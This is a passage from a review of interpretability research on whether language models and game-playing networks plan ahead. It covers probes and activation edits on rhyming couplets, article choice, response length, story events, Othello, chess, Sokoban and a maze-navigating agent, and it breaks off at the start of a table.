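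Then they tested whether the decoded information determined the animal. They paired prompts that had led to different animals and, at every layer, replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. Every model they tested switched to the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change at all. The text leading up to the animal did not seem to prepare for it either. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

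Hanna and Ameisen have the stronger case. Their patch replaced everything that a probe at the last token could have used, so they cannot simply have missed the right layer or direction. However, the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt while writing. A plan spread over several tokens might have survived, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would have had to change all the relevant features to produce a strong effect. They also tested only one of the six properties. So far, Dong and colleagues have shown that the properties are decodable and have left causal tests to future work.

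### Length and final answers

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied response length with linear probes and stronger baselines. On school maths problems, a probe at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B missed the length of the answer by 42.3 tokens on average. Always guessing the median missed by 58.7 tokens, and a regression on the prompt's length and wording missed by 50.5. The visible text therefore accounts for

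(58.7 − 50.5) / (58.7 − 42.3) = 8.2 / 16.4 = 50%

of the probe's advantage. No method could have been perfect, because the model picks its tokens with some randomness. Repeated answers to the same problem differed from their typical length by about 35 tokens.

The estimate also changed as the model wrote. Counting down from the first estimate gave an average error of 44.0 tokens over the course of an answer, while taking a new probe reading at every token gave an average error of 36.6. Across three models and seven datasets, new readings were more accurate than the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 comparisons.

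Models often use the word "Wait" to take back a step of their reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. The model's activations may have encoded that more work remained, or the probe may just have learned that long continuations follow that word.

Merzouk and colleagues could make Llama's answers longer or shorter by adding the probe's direction to its activations, although they did not check whether a random direction would do the same. They avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the length estimate. A representation of a problem's difficulty, for example, would help the model write its first step and also predict the solution's length. The results also exclude answers longer than 1,024 tokens, including about a third of the responses in the dataset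 of long reasoning problems.

A developer could skip a model's reasoning if a probe could predict the final answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing an explanation. They set a confidence threshold on separate data, aiming for predictions that were right 90% of the time. The model wrote its explanation only when the probe's confidence fell below the threshold. Over 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

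On average, accuracy rose slightly. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would have reproduced its mistakes and left accuracy unchanged, so some of the probe's predictions must have been correct where the model's eventual answers were wrong. The probe was therefore at least partly predicting the correct answer, which is often easy to infer from the prompt. For example, whether a film review is positive depends on the review, not on what the model writes later.

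The same method could predict some refusals. In tests with harmful and harmless requests, the probe made confident predictions for 83% of the requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. It made confident predictions less often about whether the model would decline to answer an unanswerable question, and it could not reliably predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. The evidence on correctness is mixed, however, because Dong and colleagues predicted it better than chance.

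A probe can also detect a failure without predicting it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines responses that degenerate into loops. In Apertus and Llama models, probes flagged most loops before they began. In a Mistral model, they detected 99% of the failures but flagged tokens just before a loop no more often than earlier tokens. On text from sources not used in training, the early-warning rate was only 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, and the first flag typically came after the loop had started.

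### Paragraphs and events

ParaScopes are decoders that try to recover a whole paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. One version copies those activations into an almost empty prompt and lets the model write. Another converts them into a vector from which a separate model generates text. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reconstructions resembled the real paragraph about as closely as text the model wrote from the paragraph's first five tokens. They often got the general subject right but lost most of the detail. There was little sign of the new topic before the blank line. The model needs the topic at the blank line to choose its opening words, so this could be another case of breadcrumbs.

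Stories allow a test over longer distances. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and used another language model to mark 23,355 significant events. Each event could involve a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. The researchers then tested whether linear probes could predict these types of change from the activation at the end of an earlier event.

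Probes on the activations could decode the types at least four events ahead in all four models. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on embeddings of the visible text, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. They scored the probes and the text predictors by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For the next event in stories by the model OLMo, guessing from the overall frequencies scored 0.47, the better of the two main text predictors scored 0.61 and the activation probe scored 0.70. The activation probes also scored highest for the next event in the other three models, but from the second event onwards they never reliably beat both text predictors.

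Probes' ability to decode distant events is therefore weak evidence that a model looks ahead. An unresolved quarrel makes a later change between characters more likely, and a reader could predict that from the text alone. The probes' advantage over text predictors at the next event is more suggestive, though a better text predictor might reduce it. Decoding accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a probe could steer the model. Adding a probe's direction to OLMo's activations raised or lowered the share of events between characters as intended, but the same method failed in Gemma, whose upcoming events were the easiest to decode.

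### Looking further ahead, and at alternatives

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on a task that can't be done well without considering later steps. They compressed all the activations over the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the final activation behind each later token, and measured the mutual information between the codes. They used this method instead of training a probe for a chosen property.

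In the grammar, this information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens, much as look-ahead signals fade in ordinary text. But it stayed high along the route in the path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a network in random order and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

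Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points. When a model correctly wrote one route, its activations over the prompt still carried information about the other correct route. They carried 7.6 times as much about it as about the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long routes. These figures are for models with ordinary next-token training, which solved 92% of the short puzzles and 60% of the long ones.

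The decoy makes this better evidence than decodability alone, because a model that only stored the network would not be expected to favour the correct route. To choose a good first step, the model has to work out which points lead to the goal, so information about later points is useful immediately. But the measure is correlational and averaged over many puzzles, so it cannot show that the model compared the two routes before choosing one.

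## Does the model use the plan that a probe finds?

Only editing a model's activations can show whether it uses what a probe decodes. Rhyming couplets suit this test because the rhyme comes at a predictable place, several words after the model could first have chosen it. If the model plans the carrot couplet, replacing its representation of "rabbit" with that of another word at the line break should change the second line, including the words before the rhyme. The edit should not change the line if the model improvises.

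### Replacing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues split Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features, which are learned components that each tend to respond to one concept. They expected to find improvisation, but they traced the features that contributed to "rabbit" back to the newline token at the end of the first line. Features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et" were active just before the newline, and these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline itself.

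The researchers then suppressed both candidates, added a "green" feature from another poem, and tried this edit at one token after another. The edit affected the final word only when made at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". "Habit" and "rabbit" both rhyme with "grab it", so suppressing "rabbit" must have changed the choice of word and not just the rhyme sound.

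The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to "rabbit". They promoted a group of features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison. The representation therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads quite naturally to its last word.

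Injecting a word at the newline shows that the model can write towards it, but not that the model would have represented a word there itself. Suppressing a word the model already represented is better evidence of what it normally does, but Lindsey and colleagues found such words in only about half of the poems. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often it does so.

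### Transcoders and feature circuits

The features in these experiments come from a transcoder. In a language model, the layers that work on each position separately are MLPs, and a single unit in one of them often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce an MLP's output from its input by way of a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given token:

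z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z is the list of features and f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen3 models have 163,840 features per layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total, which can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

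Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. To edit it, they change its value from z to z′ and add the difference to the MLP's output:

Δ = W_dec (z′ − z)

Suppose a feature has the value 2 and its column in W_dec is (1, 0, −1). Setting the feature to zero adds (−2, 0, 2) to the output, and multiplying it by five adds (8, 0, −8).

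A feature circuit is a graph of how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output token's score. To compute it, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, add a correction for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns fixed. One feature's direct effect on another then involves only multiplication and addition, so they can calculate it exactly. But the circuit leaves out any feature that works by changing where the model attends, and nobody can interpret the correction terms. Researchers therefore treat the circuit as a hypothesis and test it by editing the original model.

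An ordinary probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. A transcoder produces a set of features that researchers can search, which is how Lindsey and colleagues found a plan they hadn't expected. The set may be incomplete, though, so failing to find a planning feature is weak evidence that the model has no plan.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied this method to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as that of a person who handles financial records. The right article was "an" in 105 cases and "a" in the rest. All the models did well on "a". The two smallest never wrote "an", while the largest wrote it in more than 80% of those 105 cases.

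The smaller models could fail even when they knew the answer. In a similar task, the model had to subtract one number of animals from another and write "is" or "are" before the result. Small models often wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb.

In the circuits, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero where the model had succeeded, and "an" became less likely. Where the model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and a model can produce it without using the noun.

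The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" largely through intermediate features that promote the article, rather than directly by resembling the output weights for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with the other features held fixed, so that only direct effects remained, most of the effect disappeared. The model could still be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where similar edits also worked.

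The mechanism is not general. The models had few planning features for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and editing those had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen call the English planning circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models nascent. The planning features in these models influenced the article, but fewer of them were active when the models got "an" wrong.

A simpler edit gives a similar result in more models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They averaged the activations at one token near the end of the question, separately for questions whose answer was "an eye" and questions whose answer was "a heart". They then added the difference between the two averages to the activation of a new question. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun also shifted the choice of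 article before it.

They also checked whether steering changed the answer or only the word before it. In one question, 4 of 7 keys were lost and the model had to give the number left. Steering Gemma-3-27B towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never continued with "1", so the wrong verb alone could not explain the wrong number. The effect was unusually large for this question, and on most questions the number rarely changed.

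These are plans by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but very short ones, which reach past a single word.

### Couplets in Qwen3

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models complete them. The largest model with a transcoder, which has 14 billion parameters, produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. For the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

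The model's circuit looks more like improvisation than planning. The model begins the second line with little sign of where that line will end. As the end approaches, "near-end" features that detect it become active and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves features for the sound "-ayed". Strengthening the near-end features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two words sooner, except for the smallest. Suppressing them reduced the rate of rhyming to below 20% in couplets that those models had rhymed correctly.

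Next, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for another couplet's sound by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they asked whether the words written under steering prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, then

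P(new rhyme | steered line) > P(new rhyme | original line)

The two were about equal. Steering changed the words in between, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, though, a feature for "night" became active near the end of the line, before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of steered outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase before it.

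The rabbit couplet itself gave a similar result in a smaller model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the first line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met all the criteria. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote it.

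The same model did meet these criteria in some programming tasks. When writing code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write a comma and then an instruction containing the index "1". Suppressing a feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The model seems to have written the comma because it planned to write the index. However, closing the bracket ends the instruction, so "1" would have disappeared whatever caused the change. The stronger evidence is that the suppressed feature represented "1" in particular.

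### What the newline stores and what the model uses

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, so few models have them. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used only linear probes and activation patching, which made it possible to compare 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment was a control on ordinary text. The models continued 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, and probes were trained to predict tokens further and further ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token was.

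They then did the same for 1,200 couplets. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than the eight-token probes had predicted ordinary text. The newline probes also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. The gap between the two positions was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, but not in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Gemma-3 models had a gap at every size, which grew from 0.11 in accuracy at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

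The control shows that a distant word can't be decoded from just any activation. But it cannot show that the model has chosen its rhyme, because the first line of a couplet restricts the ending in a way that ordinary text doesn't. If the newline stores only the sound of "fright", a probe can still learn that "night" is a likely rhyme. Ma and Rui raised this possibility and used patching to test whether the models rely on what the newline stores.

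They paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model completed the "fright" version, they replaced one of its activations with the one from the "fear" version and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fright" or "fear". One successful replacement produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations at every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the newline.

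| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the newline had a substantial effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. Patching layer 33 at the newline switched the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%), the most for any single layer. Around layer 30, patches stopped working at the last word and started working at the newline. Ma and Rui conclude that the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline at that depth.

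They traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost exclusively from the newline to the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of all five at the newline switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter version, which passed on only what the heads had read from the last word, switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

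All the patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Steering with average activations, which used far more prompts, gave the same contrast between the three largest models. Still, Ma and Rui concede that an inserted activation might influence the rhyme even if the model doesn't normally use information at the newline to choose it.

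### Steering towards a rhyme

Maar and colleagues also tested the newline in their couplet experiments. They sorted 1,050 first lines into ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and steered models from one family to another at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

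Their test for backward planning removed the first line so that nothing in the prompt indicated a rhyme. For example, the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" was written to rhyme with "brick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to fill in the ending. If the model still chose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the rest of the line must have been leading to that rhyme.

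In every model, the original rhyme family came back more often than expected by chance. Steered lines led back to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led back to their own. For example, steering the "brick" couplet towards "-ain" changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

The two tests differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model while it completed each line, so the new sound was available whichever line it was completing. This could hide a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so they could detect even a weak hint in the second. A phrase such as "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain", so a positive result may reflect preparation over the last two or three words rather than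 a plan for the whole line.

In an analysis of Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but the information they retrieved usually affected word choice only near the end of the second line.

A model can use the newline without needing it. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma-3-27B from attending to either the newline or the last word, it could still rhyme by using the other. It failed only when they blocked both, although the second line prepared for the rhyme best when both were available.

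### A stress test on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tested whether the Claude result extends to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin divided the result into three claims: the edit works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the claim about a single position held up. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering was effective at exactly one token, but that token was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote the rhyme. Steering random features also had its largest effects there, though they were much smaller. Steering made the target word likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations. Features related to the coming rhyme were no more common at the newline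 than elsewhere.

Those prompts ended just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompts at the newline, steered the models there, and let them write the whole line. Gemma-2-2B began the line with the injected word, "around", in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme.

An automatic count made the injection look more successful than it was. It recorded a success whenever the line ended in the same sound as "around", and successes rose from 21 to 38. But some of these lines repeated "around", the injected word. Among lines that did not contain it, successes fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the data, but no way of counting showed a convincing redirection.

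The choice of features may explain part of the contrast with Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a rhyme that the model had written. Jacopin had no tools for doing this on the open transcoders, and instead searched for features that raise the score of particular words. Such a feature is likely to make the model write the word immediately, and the search would miss a plan stored in some other form.

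The last experiment avoids this problem by patching whole activations. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Replacing the newline's activation with the one from the paired poem at every layer of Gemma-2-2B switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without a patch. The difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. The newline's activations differed between the paired poems, so the token stored something about the word before it, but this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

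The figure of 1,260 makes the result look a little more decisive than it is. Without a patch, Gemma-2-2B produced the intended rhyme in only

357 / 1,260 = 28%

of the lines. Even if the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, one would expect roughly 350 lines to switch, not all 1,260. Eleven is still very far below that.

Jacopin reports that the experiments failed to recover a plan at the newline, but does not claim to have shown that none exists there. The patching result covers only one model, because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on these prompts to be tested. The small models may lack an ability that appears in larger models, and the results provide no evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin believes is at least hundreds of times larger.

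### Why the studies disagree

The experiments changed different things at different tokens, which accounts for much of the disagreement about whether small models plan.

| Study | Models | What the edit changed | Did the rhyme change? | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned word at the newline | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes, in the examples shown |
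| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme sound at the end of line one | About 40% in larger models | Mostly not |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for the later word | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Activation at the newline | Only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme sound at the last word or newline | Yes at the last word; clearly at the newline in two models | Yes, more than chance |
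| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B | Activation at the newline | No | Not tested |

Editing a model's representation of the last word of the first line is close to changing the poem. If the model processes "fright" as though it were "fear", its second line will rhyme with "fear" even if it improvises that line and uses the first line's sound only when it reaches the end. Successful steering at that token therefore shows that the model uses the sound of the first line, as any rhyming model must, but not that it has chosen a word in advance. This is why Maar and colleagues can report an effect from 1 billion parameters upwards while Jacopin finds none at the newline of a model in the same size range.

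An effect at the newline suggests a plan more strongly but has a similar weakness. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy information from the last word, and the model could use that copy at the end of the next line just as easily as the original. Evidence for a plan has to come from the choice between rhyming words, or from the words leading up to the rhyme.

Claude 3.5 Haiku passes both tests, since editing "rabbit" produced "habit" and removed the comparison. In open models, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the newline, and shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They used only one test prompt, but the result suggests that Gemma-3-27B represents more than the rhyme sound. Its lines also lead up to the rhyme, so among the open models it is the best candidate for one that plans couplets.

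Size matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the newline while Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, does not. The model families also differ in architecture and training data, and no study has isolated the cause. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. The training text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicts, so a model that fails to prepare for a noun still receives the right article. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, may put more pressure on it to plan. If so, newer models with more of this training could plan further ahead than any model in these experiments.

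The evidence for a latent plan is strongest for some couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku and for the articles and verbs that Qwen3-14B chooses to fit a later word. The evidence for Gemma-3-27B's couplets is good but comes from few prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes can predict the rhyme from the newline token, but replacing everything stored there almost never changes the rhyme, because the models take it from the word before the newline.

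## Can probes recover an agent's plan and its picture of the task?

Couplets can show whether a model plans a single word, but an agent in a maze or a game has to make a series of choices, and it needs some picture of its situation to choose well. Games have exact rules, so researchers can calculate the true position and the best move and compare both with the probe's output. The most convincing results come from small networks trained on a single game. When a language model acts as an agent in a maze, probes recover a rough map of the maze, but the evidence that they recover a plan is much weaker.

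### Board games and block puzzles

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip the discs they trap. Othello-GPT has the architecture of a language model, but its only input was the list of moves, with one token for each square. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

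Nonlinear probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position in predicting the legal moves on the new board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The researchers edited every layer from the middle of the model onwards because later layers would otherwise have used unedited board information.

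The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. Colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two, just as it cannot tell whether two numbers have the same sign. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Simply adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these also learn the layout of the board.

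Othello-GPT's board represents the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero for evidence about future moves. Leela is a transformer but not a language model, since it takes in a chess position and outputs a score for each move. It normally works with a search program, which the researchers switched off. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. A probe predicted with 92% accuracy which square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was 15% accurate.

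The researchers also patched the activation at that future square with one from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching other squares had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the square where the first move lands. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

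Leela doesn't always play the line it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The winning continuation was still decodable, and patching it still affected the probability of the correct move, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. Steering against that preference recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles. A representation can therefore affect the output without determining it, and predicting Leela's move from the decoded line would have given the wrong answer in these puzzles.

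The best evidence that an agent follows a decoded plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned by trial and error, which again is not a language model. For each square, a linear probe with 160 parameters predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the visible position alone could not explain their success. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate.

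They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They used the probe's directions to edit the activations, marking the short route as unused and starting the agent on the long one. With edits at the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

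Even in Sokoban, the decoded plan may be incomplete. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, point out that box directions don't specify the order in which the agent will move the boxes or how it will walk from one to the next. A later analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), reads the plan directly from individual channels of the network, without probes.

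Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, fine-tuned the language models Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging piles of coloured blocks. At the first of six steps, a linear probe could predict the block involved in the sixth with 51% accuracy. Guessing among six colours would give about 17%, but a probe trained on the prompt's text might also beat guessing, because the prompt describes the final arrangement, which the last step has to complete. The researchers tested the probe on only 80 of their 400 examples, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

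In a causal test, Men and colleagues hid all the earlier moves from the model's attention and then revealed one of them. Revealing only the second move raised the probability of the correct sixth move by 0.24. They take this as proof that the model looks ahead, but a model that works out each move from scratch would also benefit from information about which blocks it had already moved.

### A language model in a maze

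GPT-OSS-20B, the maze agent that sometimes fetched a useless key, is a general language model that was not fine-tuned for mazes. Arghal and colleagues drew each maze in the prompt as rows of characters, with # for a wall, an underscore for an open cell, A for the agent and G for the goal. Each cell is one token. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from open rooms to mazes with a single route. The model receives the whole grid, writes some reasoning and outputs one move. It then gets the updated grid and starts again.

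The agent made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading for the bottom right.

The researchers saved activations from three tokens just before the reasoning and three at its end, at an early, a middle and a late layer. The map probes read formatting tokens, such as the one that opens the model's reply, which contain nothing about the maze. Any map found there must have come from other tokens through attention. Recovering this map is a weaker result than recovering the Othello board, because the prompt already contains the map, while the Othello model had to work out the board from a list of moves. The maze probe tests how much of the map the model has carried forward from the prompt.

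The map probe receives an activation and one cell's x and y coordinates, and predicts whether the cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Applying it to every cell produces a complete map. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly.

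That conclusion doesn't follow, because a linear probe with this input could not have drawn most mazes. Its score for "wall" at a given cell is

s(x, y) = w·h + ax + by + c

and the difference between the scores of two cells in the same maze is

s(x₁, y₁) − s(x₂, y₂) = a(x₁ − x₂) + b(y₁ − y₂)

The activation h cancels out, so the probe scores one cell above another by the same fixed amount in every maze. It could not locate scattered walls even if the activation had a separate entry for each cell, set to 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues gave each square its own weights, which avoids this problem. A linear probe of that kind would be a fairer test here.

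The MLP probe recovers the agent's true cell in 72% to 100% of cases and the goal's in 83% to 99%, depending on grid size, but it also labels neighbouring cells as agent or goal. If the researchers keep only the most likely cell for each, the error averages less than two cells even in the largest grids. The probe finds walls much less reliably, which is a serious gap in a map for navigation because a wall can block the direct route.

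The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations to hold less about the surroundings and more about the next move. But the model may not have lost the map, since the grid is still in the prompt and attention can retrieve it when needed. Not all spatial information declined, either. The average error of a probe for the distance to the goal fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after.

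### Judging moves against the decoded map

An agent that walks away from the goal might still be pursuing it with a wrong map. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step, kept the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, and calculated the best moves on that map. They could then mark each move twice, once against the real grid and once against the decoded one. What they call recovery is

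(moves wrong in the real grid but right in the decoded one) / (all moves wrong in the real grid)

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the probe's output. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these matches would occur by chance. If the goal lies above and to the right in an open room, "up" and "right" are both best moves, so two of the four possible moves would count as best even on an unrelated map. Recovery was highest (88.4%) in sparse grids, where several moves are often equally good, and lowest (37.4%) in the densest mazes, where only one move is ever best. To measure how much chance contributes, one could swap in the decoded map of a different maze with the same size and density, and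 count how many of the agent's mistakes would be best moves on that map.

The decoded map also makes correct moves look like mistakes. Arghal and colleagues report that in the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid. In the largest grids, the figure was 61.1%. Combining these figures with the agent's accuracy gives approximate shares of all its moves.

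| Share of all moves | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
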